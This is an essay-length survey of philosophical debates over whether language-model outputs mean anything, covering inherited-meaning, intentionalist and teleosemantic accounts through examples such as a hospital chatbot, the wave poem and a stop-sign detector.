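Koch and Wheeler look for something in the making of the model that replaces a speaker's intention to refer. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch's conclusion can be reached more easily. The word "crepuscular" means "active at dawn and dusk" because of how English speakers use it, even if most of them don't know the word. Green calls this *linguistic meaning*, as opposed to what a speaker means by a word. He could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it has a noun and a verb, and his words would still mean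 that the dog barks.

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, used the term *phatic act* for uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green reads this as requiring only sensitivity to grammar. Language models have that sensitivity, but dust that settles into the shape of a sentence does not. Green concludes that the chatbot's words are real words with their usual meanings, whether or not the model understands them. His argument covers names as well as "not", "every" and "must", which nobody could have introduced by pointing at something.

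Green also disputes Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. A model without perception can't, for instance, look at a beach ball and call it red, as a person can. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch (2025) replies that he meant that models' makers designed them to continue people's naming practices, not that models work as people do or have all of their abilities. Someone who could not recognise Feynman can still talk about him, so perception is not a condition for reference.

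Koch then makes two objections to Green. The first is that a phatic act does require an intention to produce words of a particular language. If a woman's cough sounds exactly like "go", she has not said "go". This objection does little to weaken Green's argument, because the cough, like the dust, is not sensitive to grammar.

The other objection is more serious. Suppose Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", and someone he has never heard of happens to be called that. Koch knows his grammar, but he has not referred to this person. To rule this out, Green would have to require that a speaker get the name from people who already use it for its bearer, and he would then need a chain like Koch's. He probably needs one for ordinary words too. "Gift" is a noun in both English and German, and in German it means "poison". If the hospital's chatbot writes "gift", something in its history has to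 make it the English noun.

Mandelkern and Linzen describe this history as a matter of belonging to a *speech community*. In their example, Luke is taking a logic class and has read only one sentence about Peano, which falsely stated that Peano, rather than Kurt Gödel, proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, although the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Unlike the ants, Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Speakers also rely on experts. A man who can't tell an elm from a beech says something false if he points at an elm and calls it a beech, because his word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

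A language model that learned from Luke's sentence would also refer to Peano if it belonged to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model would belong. Models use language in ordinary ways, which supports counting them as members, but membership may also require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. A child who can't yet talk about reference has this intention and an ant doesn't, but Mandelkern and Linzen consider language models a much harder case.

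Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned language only from text on a screen. They expect most people to accept that he has joined the linguistic community and can refer to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human being who can write "Get me out of here!" and mean it. In an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Baggio and Murphy dispute even the premise that history outside the speaker settles what words refer to.

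The patient also belongs to the community of English speakers, and she settles what "the tablet" means, which the training text could not do. Green gives the example "The metal is not warm enough", which means one thing to somebody keeping a plate of food warm and another to a blacksmith. He thinks a model's human partners can settle what such words mean in a given situation, even if the model can't.

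Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and hold that the meaning of a system's words depends on what an interpreter could come to know from them. Lederman and Mahowald object that a frog might have evolved to croak only before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". People could learn about the weather from the frog, but it would not be speaking English. They also deny that a model's words get their meaning from whoever typed the prompt. If software sent a model random prompts and one happened to be a sensible request, they think the answer would be just as meaningful as if a person had asked. Both objections fit the hospital's case, in which the patient can choose between the meanings "tablet" already has but can't make it mean "spoon" by reading it that way.

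### Two Flemings and a neighbour

All of these accounts work fairly well for "Take the tablet with food", but other sentences are harder for them. Suppose a patient asks the hospital's chatbot who discovered penicillin, and it writes, "Fleming discovered penicillin." In the training text, "Fleming" sometimes refers to Alexander, the bacteriologist, and sometimes to Ian, who wrote the James Bond novels. When a person says "Fleming", her intention determines which chain she continues. Koch's model has no intentions, and its design connects it equally to both chains.

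Green discusses a similar case, in which a model has learned "Aristotle" from texts about the philosopher and from texts about the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. He accepts that the name is then ambiguous. A mention of the four causes or of Jackie Onassis will usually settle which man is meant, but sometimes nothing will. Wheeler can easily explain such cases, because on his account the model distinguishes the bearers of a name by the descriptions that go with each. Koch could say that the word "penicillin" selects the bacteriologist's chain. But then he too needs something like descriptions to choose between chains, even if the chosen chain then determines whom the name refers to.

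Now suppose the patient types that her neighbour Maeve will collect the prescription, and the chatbot writes, "Maeve should bring identification." No training text mentions this Maeve. Lederman and Mahowald should find this case easy, because the patient's own "Maeve" has basic meaning and the chatbot has copied it. Koch allows that a chatbot could take over a name in this way, but only for the length of the conversation, since most models do not add users' messages to their training data. The model was not trained on this name, so the continuity between the patient's use and the chatbot's must come from a more general result of training, the model's tendency to reuse names as the preceding text uses them.

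Wheeler's account changes most between the two sentences. Like Wheeler when he filled in the bank's form, the patient meant a particular person, and a computer then processed her words. By his own reasoning, the chatbot's "Maeve" should refer to the neighbour through the kind of chain that he denies for "Fleming". Green's account also depends on the patient, because no convention of English connects the name with the neighbour, and so sensitivity to grammar can't provide the connection.

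### False statements

Finally, suppose the chatbot writes, "Fleming discovered insulin." The company that trained the model and the hospital that uses it both want true answers, and this one is false. None of these philosophers thinks the sentence is meaningless because it is false. For Lederman and Mahowald, a sentence can be intelligible without being true. Their account allows for a model that gives the wrong date for Shakespeare's birth, but it would count against the account if a model regularly answered such questions with gibberish. For Koch, the name "Fleming" refers to Fleming even if the rest of the sentence is false of him.

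Neither of these accounts explains why the sentence is a fault in the chatbot. If someone on the internet wrote that Fleming discovered insulin, the chatbot may have just passed on that person's mistake, as a working photocopier reproduces a false page. If nobody ever wrote it, then no person made the claim, even though people supplied all the words.

Wheeler can explain the fault. The makers designed the system to give true answers and it has given a false one, like a thermostat that shows 70 degrees in a freezing room. He has more trouble explaining why the sentence still means that Fleming discovered insulin. The designers' wish for true sentences can't settle this, because a sentence has to mean something before it can be true or false. The thermostat's makers also decided that the figures on its display would stand for the temperature, but ChatGPT's makers made no such decision about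 each word. At most they intended its words to have their usual English meanings, in which case the meanings come from English speakers. The most plausible position is therefore a combination of the accounts, in which the history of the words determines what the sentence means and the purposes of the designers or the hospital make its being false a fault.

Wheeler's treatment of names leads to a real disagreement with Koch. Suppose that everything a model had learned about Peano came from the one false sentence that Luke read. The model would then describe Peano as the man who proved arithmetic incomplete, a description that fits Gödel. On a description theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description, so the model's sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is about Gödel and is true. On Koch's account the sentence is about Peano and is false, which is how anyone marking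 a logic exam would judge it. This problem rarely arises with famous people, because most of what others write about them is correct. But a model might have learned of an obscure doctor from a single web page that credits her with a colleague's discovery. If it repeated the claim, a description theory would count the sentence as a truth about the colleague.

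## The view that a model's sentences mean nothing without a speaker's intention

The accounts of inherited meaning all replace a speaker's intention with something else, such as a chain of earlier uses, a design or the rules of English. Other writers deny that anything can replace it. On their view, a chatbot that writes "Take the tablet with food" produces a string of marks that only looks like a sentence. If they are right, the machine's output has no meaning that could be separate from people's.

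### The poem on the beach

The best-known argument for this view comes from *Against Theory* (1982), in which the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone walking along a beach who finds marks in the sand that spell out the first stanza of William Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal". Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza.

The walker can explain this in two ways. She can suppose that somebody wrote the poem, even if the author would have to be a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost. Or she can attribute the marks to erosion or some other natural process. In that case, Knapp and Michaels said, the marks only happen to resemble words and mean nothing, so they are not a poem without an author.

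Their premise is that "the meaning of a text is simply identical to the author's intended meaning". On this view, a reader who treats marks as language already supposes that someone meant something by them, so she cannot first understand the words and then decide whether to look for an intention.

Knapp and Michaels applied this to computers. Since there is no language without intention, they wrote, "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions". The wave poem alone therefore can't show that a chatbot's sentences are meaningless, because that conclusion also depends on the claim that the chatbot has no intentions, and the poem provides no evidence about that.

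### Peace signs and bots

In *Against Theory, now with bots!*, Siraganian uses the argument against people who think phone assistants such as Siri and Alexa produce meaningful speech. Her main opponents are the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover, who want the law to protect computer output as speech because the people who receive it find it meaningful. In their version of the example, the walker finds a peace sign that the tides have left in the sand at a time of political unrest. They think its meaning doesn't depend on whether a human or an "oceanic agent" made it, because meaning lies with the receiver.

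Siraganian replies that an ocean is not any kind of agent, since agents act on intentions. Without the "oceanic agent", the marks are just an accident that looks like a peace sign. A walker may mistake erosion for writing, or the reverse, but her mistake does not change what the marks are.

The literary scholar Toril Moi objects that anyone on that beach would immediately recognise the words as words, and could hardly make herself forget how to read and see only marks. Siraganian answers that a person who reads the lines has already taken them as intentional, whatever she says she is doing. This may be true of readers, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because if a reader's assumptions can't make marks meaningful, they also can't show that only intended marks are meaningful.

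A chatbot's sentences are also hard to classify as either authored or accidental. Siraganian says that a sign created for human communication expresses a human intention. The hospital set up its chatbot for that purpose, so the chatbot's advice is not an accident in the way the wave poem is. But nobody intended the particular sentence "Take the tablet with food".

Siraganian could appeal to a test she cites from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. An action is intentional if it makes sense to ask why someone did it and to expect a reason, not just a cause. The hospital's managers can give a reason for running a chatbot, perhaps that patients need advice at night. But if a patient asks them why it wrote "with food" and not "on an empty stomach", they can give only a cause, the probabilities the network computed. The winning lottery ball also fails this test, because nobody had a reason for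 making it come out, yet it still has a meaning. So the choice leaves out signs that nobody intends one by one but that come from a process people set up to produce signs. Siraganian could reply that the lottery's organisers fixed the meaning of every ball in advance, and that nobody did this for the chatbot's sentences. The remaining question is whether design intentions or the conventions of English can fix the meaning of those sentences instead.

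### What counts as an intention

The claim that words mean exactly what their speaker intends has odd results even for people. The doctor with the stopped watch pointed at the wrong room and said "in two hours", intending Mary to have her medication at six. If his words meant exactly what he intended, the nurse disobeyed him by giving the medication to Jane, who was in that room, at seven, two hours after he spoke.

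Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, raises a similar problem about student essays. A student writing an essay wants above all to finish the assignment with a satisfactory grade, so she imitates what she thinks academic writing sounds like. Her teacher may be able to explain better than anyone which phrases she brought from school, which she borrowed from scholars, and how she covered the gaps between them. But the student would not recognise this explanation as what she meant. Katz asks what kind of intention this could be if the person who supposedly has it can't recognise it.

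In *What if?*, Bewes, a literary critic whose work Michaels has attacked, holds that intentions contribute to a text's meaning but don't determine it. He cites Toni Morrison's *Playing in the Dark*, which shows that readers can find the long history of Africans and African Americans in the works of Edgar Allan Poe, Willa Cather and Ernest Hemingway, whatever those writers intended. He also thinks the idea of intention has broadened over the years. Nicholas Brown, who supports Knapp and Michaels, says an intention need not be an event in the artist's mind, and that a purposiveness in the work itself would count. Bewes is willing to accept intentions of that sort, but suspects the word now covers every possible attempt to say what a work means.

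Stretching the idea of intention in this way weakens the case against chatbots. If an intention is something a speaker has in mind, the doctor, the student and Poe are all awkward cases for Knapp and Michaels. Those cases are easier to explain if an intention is a purpose that readers can find in the text, but readers can also find a purpose in the chatbot's advice.

### The octopus and the parrots

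The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, and the communicative intention someone uses the form to express. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation.

They illustrated the argument with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in her friend's place. It can keep up small talk. When she describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can send back praise, because her friend used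 to praise such things. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help her because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

The octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of what systems trained on text could do, since today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This does not refute the claim about meaning, because people have written a great deal about bears, and a chatbot may simply be an octopus that has listened to many more cables. The argument also never applied to models trained on images as well as text, which are now common. Mandelkern and Linzen's example of Luke, who could refer to Peano after reading one false sentence about him, also counts against the idea that using a word requires contact with the thing it names.

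Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues gave the view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). A stochastic, or random, parrot strings words together by how likely they are to follow one another, without reference to meaning. People, by contrast, use language to convey intentions to other people, whose minds they try to model as they speak.

Underwood (2023), in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, points out that Knapp and Michaels made a different claim. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* treats meaning and intention as separate things and argues that in a language model, meaning is not grounded in intention. Knapp and Michaels hold that meaning and intention are the same thing, so it makes no sense to speak of grounding one in the other.

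Underwood was writing for *Again Theory* (2023), a Critical Inquiry forum that reconsidered the wave poem in light of language models. Matthew Kirschenbaum introduced it, and the other contributors included Siraganian and Hannes Bajohr. Knapp and Michaels had not changed their minds. As Katz reads their position, what ChatGPT produces is not really text, and people who take it to mean something are deluded, though perhaps pleasantly and harmlessly.

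Underwood disagrees. He thinks the success of language models supports twentieth-century theorists such as Claude Lévi-Strauss and Michel Foucault, who explained meaning as collective rather than as the product of one mind. The parrots paper had called the attempt to model language without communicative intent "misdirected research effort", but the attempt then succeeded. Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025), which he discusses in an interview with Manley, also argues that language models support older structuralist theories, because the models have separated language from cognition.

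Success of this kind can't decide the matter. Knapp and Michaels could say that the models produce excellent likenesses of language, as the sea would if it produced lines of Wordsworth every day. Underwood also complicates his own case by noting that GPT-3, an earlier model, simply continued whatever text it received, and that its developers had to train it to treat a prompt as an instruction from someone else to turn it into ChatGPT. He concludes that even language models need to make inferences about speakers and their intentions. But a system could be good at inferring other people's intentions without having any of its own.

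In *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, Bunz (2026) says that language models calculate meaning, but that this calculation has a fundamentally different place in the world from human language, even when the two look alike.

### The argument from ambiguity

The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye defend the most detailed version of the view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They don't claim that meaning and intention are identical, and they allow that people can refer to things they have had no contact with. Their argument has two premises:

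1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.
3. Therefore, the sentences that language models produce have no literal meaning.

For the first premise, they begin with words that have two senses. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is really a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, and they assume that this is what she is talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that Sita's statement is false. If so, her intention decides which kind of bat her word refers to, even though all her hearers understand it the other way. (This is compatible with the case of the doctor. A speaker may decide which sense of a word she is using and still fail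 to control whom she is pointing at.)

Other sentences leave more open. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

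Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and the conventions that link them to meanings are arbitrary. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada. Something must tie a particular utterance to one set of conventions, and they think only the speaker's attitudes can do this, namely her beliefs about what the words mean and her desire to say something with them. She need not be able to put these attitudes into words; it is enough that her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

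The examples support a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from them. If a chatbot produced the sentences about the glasses with no context, there might well be no fact about who was wearing them, but the sentences would still be about two women and a pair of red glasses. A sentence with several possible readings still means something, so the argument depends on the general claim about conventions.

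That claim is doubtful for a chatbot answering someone. The patient typed her question in English, the model learned from English text, and the hospital told it to use plain language. It is not obvious why these facts can't tie the reply to the conventions of English. In their discussion of "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves make an exception for a model that is "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. They mention this only in passing, but most of what a chatbot writes is a reply to a prompt.

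### Whether a model could have the right attitudes

The case for the second premise comes from how language models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that the software splits text into tokens according to how frequent strings of letters are, not what they mean. In English, "ee" is likely to be a token and "aa" is not. The network then works on numbers that stand for the tokens. The same kind of network can process images or proteins in this way, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that it can register that its numbers stand for words. Training rewards it only for predicting the next token.

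They also contrast the model with a New Yorker who tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers which train goes there and chooses among different ways of giving the same directions. The model picks each token partly at random, and it may answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions. The contrast is weaker when an operator turns off the randomness, which the software usually allows.

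Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word stands for the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only where the word enters the network. As the numbers pass through the layers, the network mixes in information from the preceding words, so by the later layers "bat" has different numbers after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. This doesn't show that the model intends either sense. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that an inner state with the right content should explain what the speaker says. Evidence about those later layers could therefore challenge their second premise, and some researchers do credit models with intentions.

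### Deference, "and" and the photocopier

A defender of inherited meaning can say that a model doesn't need an intention for each word, because it defers to the community whose text it learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a speaker has to intend to defer, as Kripke said about names. They add that belonging to a community doesn't determine which of two senses "bat" has in a given sentence.

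They make a sharper objection to one proposal by Cappelen and Dever, which is that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received about that name in training. Millions of men are called Muhammad. If most of the training text that uses the name is about a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a serious problem for accounts that rely on training alone, but not for those on which a chatbot can adopt a name from the conversation, as it did with the patient's neighbour Maeve.

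Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead defend machine meaning by appealing to *conceptual role semantics*, the view that a word's meaning depends on the part it plays in reasoning, which a model might learn from text alone. In the easiest case, someone who is ready to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B", arguably means *and* by the word "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND gate follows the same pattern, and that its 1s and 0s could stand for lamps being on or off. The pattern amounts to *and* only if A and B already have meaning, and they argue that a model's outputs have none.

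This reply assumes that the outputs mean nothing, so it can't also support that conclusion. It also considers only one word at a time. A single gate fits many readings, but far fewer readings of a whole language would fit the relations among all its words at once. Piantadosi and Hill would still have to explain why the right reading is about tablets and food rather than other things related in the same way.

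Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with a photocopier. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, but they say a language model responds only to statistics. They imagine a community that writes in English*, a language with the grammar and word patterns of English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and write the same strings, so the meanings would have made no difference to it.

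But a photocopier would also make the same copy whether the page's author was writing English or English*, and the copy would still mean whatever the original meant. By the same reasoning, a model trained on English* would write in English*. The example shows that the network doesn't detect meanings, but not that its words can't inherit them.

### Learning from sentences without meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use what they call *ersatz meaning* to explain how patients can learn things from a chatbot's sentences even if those sentences mean nothing. A reader in effect pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote the words, and then picks the interpretation most likely to teach her something. Suppose she asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal and can fly. She assumes that "bat" stands for the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant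 and obviously false.

They are right that people can learn from things that have no linguistic meaning. A forester learns a tree's age from its rings, which nobody wrote. The patient can therefore learn how to take her medicine even if the chatbot's sentence means nothing.

The pretence explains how she arrives at a reading, but not why that reading is so often true. She would learn nothing reliable about her medicine by pretending that a competent speaker had made some ants' tracks. A chatbot's sentences are fairly reliable on a huge range of subjects, but only when people read them as English. This is most likely because the model learned from people who used English words with their English meanings. So something other than a speaker's intention favours the English reading over the countless others, contrary to the general argument about conventions.

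Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still refuse to call this meaning. Their disagreement with Green would then be clearest when a reader makes a mistake. Suppose the patient reads the chatbot's sentence "Take the tablet with food" and thinks "tablet" means a computer. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, she has chosen an unhelpful reading, but strictly speaking she has not misunderstood the sentence, because it has no meaning to misunderstand. Green thinks the words have their ordinary English meanings, so the patient can misread them just as she could misread a pharmacist's label.

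## The view that training gives a system meanings of its own

A machine's output might also get its meaning from the machine's own history. Training preserves some of a network's internal states because of what they do, and several philosophers think a state can be about something for this reason, even if nobody knows what. Gabriel and Ghazavi, following Dennett, contrast simple tools, which mean something only through their role in people's practices, with AI systems, whose internal states may have a meaning that people don't know and that doesn't serve them.

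### A light that announces giraffes

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, approach the question through a dialogue between a philosopher and Alfred, a fictional AI engineer, about SkinVision, a program that judges from a photograph whether a mole is likely to be cancerous. Alfred says that when SkinVision prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", the doctor who reads the printout is saying something, but the program is not. The philosopher asks why the doctor's meaning matches the printed words so closely. Alfred then attributes the meaning to the programmer, who he says speaks through SkinVision much as she would through a program that prints "Hello World".

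The philosopher next imagines that the programmer makes the same result print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". If the output means whatever she wants it to mean, SkinVision is now very bad legal software. Alfred objects that training shaped the network into a medical detector, but in saying so he concedes that something other than the programmer's wishes matters to what the output means.

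The printed words complicate this example because they already have a meaning in English. So the philosopher turns to StopSignDetector, a network for self-driving cars whose only output is a small red light that blinks when the camera picks up a stop sign. Suppose the programmer decides that the light means there is a giraffe, but changes no code. It would be odd to conclude that the car now has a very bad giraffe detector.

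The example shows that a private decision can't change what the light means, but people may still have a part in determining its meaning. If the manufacturer sold the same unit to a safari park, with a manual explaining that the light means a giraffe ahead, visitors could fairly complain if it detected giraffes badly. The light would then mean one thing on the motorway and another in the park, although the network was the same in both. Anyone who wants to show that the machine has meanings of its own therefore has to look at the states of the network that switch the light on.

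Alfred also defends his view by comparing a detector that beeps at pedestrians to a hammer. He just wants the driver to swerve, and he doesn't care whether the beep means anything. The philosopher answers that Alfred could treat people the same way, as obstacles to steer around, but that he would lose something by it. Cappelen and Dever claim only that talk of content is no easier to give up for AI systems than for people, not that they have refuted Alfred.

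### Externalism without people at the centre

With an ordinary program, a reader can often find the meaning of the output in the code. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a short program that divides 5009 by every smaller whole number from 2 upwards and, since none divides it exactly, prints that 5009 is prime. Their main example, by contrast, is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Her bank shows her a diagram of the network's connections, about 150,000 of them, each with its weight, but she learns nothing from it about why 550 is a judgement of her creditworthiness.

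They think she is wrong to look only inside the system. Nobody could find out what makes a banknote valuable by studying its threads or molecules, because its value depends on what people do with it. As externalists, they hold that content likewise depends partly on a system's surroundings and history. But existing externalist theories describe human beings. Kripke's chains of naming, for example, depend on pointing and intending, and SmartCredit does neither.

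Cappelen and Dever answer that pointing and intending are just the human way of doing something more general, and they call the search for the general pattern *anthropocentric abstraction*. A theory that abstracts too little will apply only to people, while one that abstracts too much will reduce to the claim that content depends on some relation to the world. For SmartCredit, they propose that training takes the place of a naming ceremony. On their account, its output is about high risk because programmers gave it data on past borrowers whom people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and scored it on how well it matched the labels.

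An output's meaning depends on how training gives it content. Suppose a programmer called Pat mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk in a system's training data. The output means "high risk, or one of A, B and C" if its content is whatever all the borrowers with that label really have in common, but "high risk" if its content is what Pat meant by the label.

The scoring rule used in training may also affect what the output means. If a borrower is in fact high risk and the network gives this a probability of 0.01, the Brier score, a common rule, adds the squared errors for the two categories, which gives 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.96. Log-loss, the −log *p* penalty used to train language models, gives 2 with base-10 logarithms. If the network is more confident in its mistake and gives a probability of 0.001, the Brier score rises only to 1.996, but log-loss rises to 3.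 Log-loss therefore pushes a network harder to avoid extreme errors. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if most of SmartCredit's extreme errors concern people who speculate in bitcoin, the output might mean "high risk" under the Brier score and "a bitcoin speculator, or otherwise high risk" under log-loss.

Cappelen and Dever choose between such readings by adapting an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In his example, a man who believes that faces reveal character looks at a woman and wrongly concludes that she has three qualities. Somebody in New Zealand happens to have all three, but the man is still talking about the woman in front of him. Williamson's explanation is that the right theory of reference credits a speaker with as much knowledge as possible. The man can see the woman, so he can know things about her, but he knows nothing about the stranger. Cappelen and Dever replace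 the speaker's knowledge with the interpreter's, because people attribute content to AI systems in order to learn things from them. The reading of SmartCredit from which a bank learns most may depend on how many speculators apply for loans and what the bank does with the scores.

This principle makes the content less independent of people than it first seemed. Two banks could use identical copies of SmartCredit, and the same score might mean slightly different things at each because the banks need to know different things. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the score's connection with high risk comes from training and would exist even if no bank ever read the score. But training leaves many connections, and if interpreters' interests determine which one counts as the content, then the content depends partly on its readers, even though no single programmer or doctor can set it at will.

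### What a trained state is for

Ruth Millikan's theory is a better basis for independence because it doesn't mention interpreters. A heart's proper function is to pump blood, because earlier hearts' pumping explains why there are hearts today. Cappelen and Dever describe how theories of this type extend the idea from organs to representations. Whiskers helped cats get through tight spaces, so cats with whiskers had more kittens. Similarly, cats that could represent birds ate better and had more kittens. A thing keeps its function even when it fails to perform it. A diseased heart is still supposed to pump, and a cat's state can still represent a bird when the cat is stalking a leaf.

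A trained network has no kittens, but it does have a history in which some things survived because they worked:

1. The network starts with random weights, so its internal states respond to nothing in particular.
2. Each adjustment of the weights to lower the error measure strengthens whatever helped towards the label a person gave and weakens whatever got in the way.
3. After many rounds, a given internal state exists in its present form because of something its earlier versions did that lowered the error. Doing that is its function.
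4. The state is about whatever had to be present in the photograph for it to perform this function.

The last step is harder than it looks. Suppose a carmaker trains a detector on 1,000 photographs, half of which show a stop sign. The photographer worked only on fine days and pointed the camera upwards, so every stop sign appears against blue sky. None of the other photographs shows anything red against blue. The detector develops an internal state that switches on a warning light.

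| Photograph | Stop sign? | Red on blue? | Number in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign against blue sky | Yes | Yes | 500 |
| Empty road | No | No | 500 |
| Stop sign against a brick wall | Yes | No | 0 |
| Red balloon in a blue sky | No | Yes | 0 |

A state that responded to stop signs would make no mistakes on these 1,000 photographs, and neither would a state that responded to red on blue, so the error measure is the same for both. Suppose that on the road the light comes on for the balloon and stays off for the sign against the wall. The state is wrong both times if it is about stop signs, but right both times if it is about red on blue.

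The same problem arises for frogs, which snap at small dark things that fly past. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if all and only flies are small, dark and flying, a frog's history can't determine whether its brain state is about flies or about small, dark, flying things. Someone who favours "fly" can say that frogs survived because flies fed them, and that the flies' smallness and darkness provided no food. In the detector's history, matching the label corresponds to being fed. A person labelled each photograph by looking for a stop sign, and she didn't care about the sky. This is a good reason to say that the detector's state is about stop signs, but it depends on what the labeller was looking for.

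Someone who favours "red on blue" can point out that the state always responded to colours and never to the sign's eight sides or the word on it. This content doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a stop sign, and perhaps nobody had ever thought of it. But it makes the detector right about the balloon. The more closely the content follows whatever the state responds to, the harder it is for the state to be wrong, and the theory was meant to explain how a state can be wrong. So the detector can make ordinary mistakes on the reading that depends on people, but it has much less to be mistaken about on the reading that leaves them out.

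Cappelen and Dever discuss a related problem with real image classifiers. A few bits of coloured tape that would hardly distract a driver can make a network misclassify a sign. They conclude that such a network really detects some property S, a relation among pixel values that may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. They use this against people who say that the light is just reliable evidence of a stop sign and has no content. They argue that if the light tracks S, nobody has a reason to expect it to keep tracking stop signs in new photographs.

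This is too pessimistic. Engineers routinely test a network on photographs kept out of its training, and a good result is some evidence that it will continue to work. However, to reveal the fault, the test would have to include signs against brick walls, not just more photographs from the same sunny week.

### Whose function it is

Natural selection has no aims, but people chose the detector's error measure, photographs and labels. An opponent can therefore say that the function belongs to those people. On this view, the state is for detecting stop signs because the carmaker wanted a stop sign detector, just as a corkscrew is for pulling corks because its makers wanted that. Cappelen and Dever leave this open, suggesting that the relevant purpose could come from the designers, from whatever counts as survival for the AI system, or from the people and the machine together.

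One reply is that choosing what to reward is different from choosing what a state means. A shepherd who breeds dogs decides which puppies to keep, but not what goes on in a dog's head when it sees a ewe break away from the flock. The comparison is limited, because a dog's eyes and its interest in moving animals come from ancestors that nobody bred, whereas the detector had no such ancestors. Dennett argues, more ambitiously, that people's minds are also products of a design process and are no less meaningful for it.

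Another reply separates the origin of a function from what sustains it. Suppose the carmaker goes bankrupt and everyone who worked on the detector forgets about it. The detector's history stays the same, so on Millikan's theory its states keep their functions. Its meaning would then come from people but, unlike a road sign's, no longer depend on what they intend or how they interpret it. That difference is real, but ordinary tools can also keep the functions people gave them, as a corkscrew at the bottom of the sea is still for pulling corks.

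The best reply is that training can select something nobody wanted. If the detector's state is about red on blue, the carmaker didn't give it that content on purpose or even know about it. Cappelen and Dever develop this idea in a story about a bank. A programmer trains a network to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. Later she realises that some mistakes cost more than others, and retrains it to minimise the money lost. The network now makes more mistakes if its "yes" still means "will repay", but not if "yes" has come to mean "won't cost much". Finally she lets it accept and refuse loans as it likes and tells it only how well the bank is doing overall. Profits rise sharply. When the head of the bank asks what the program is looking for, the programmer doesn't know.

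The programmer could say that the program looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances, since this is what she rewarded. Cappelen and Dever compare this with a human adviser who studies the old loan files alone in his office and develops a method that works. If he said he looked for loans that would improve the bank's finances, his employer would think he was keeping the method to himself. That goal explains why he looks for some feature of the applications, but it isn't the feature itself. By the same reasoning, people set the program's goal, but the program responds to some property that nobody chose and perhaps nobody could describe. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a program that can revise its own scoring rule, which would take the content another step away from the programmer.

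This is a stronger case than StopSignDetector on the content question, but it assumes that the program is looking for a single property. The adviser has a method he could explain, whereas the network might respond to ten thousand small features of the applications that have nothing in common except their effect on the decision. "What it is looking for" would then be a misleading description. Experiments can help by testing whether networks contain states that correspond to definite features no one supplied.

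Unexpected behaviour also isn't always a sign of new content. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting itself after training and gradually comes to disagree with its original labels. It might be correcting doctors' mistakes, in which case its output is still about cancer. It might have found a medically more useful category that only partly overlaps with what doctors call cancer. Or it might have drifted into tracking a useless combination of blood chemicals. At first its makers would see only growing disagreement, and they would need to follow up the patients to find out which had happened.

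### Training on text

A detector's labels are at least about things in photographs, but a language model begins by learning to predict words, so it is less clear that its internal states have any function that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think they can. For a state to be about something, they argue, information about that thing must have reached the system through a causal connection, and the system's history must have given the state a function that involves the world.

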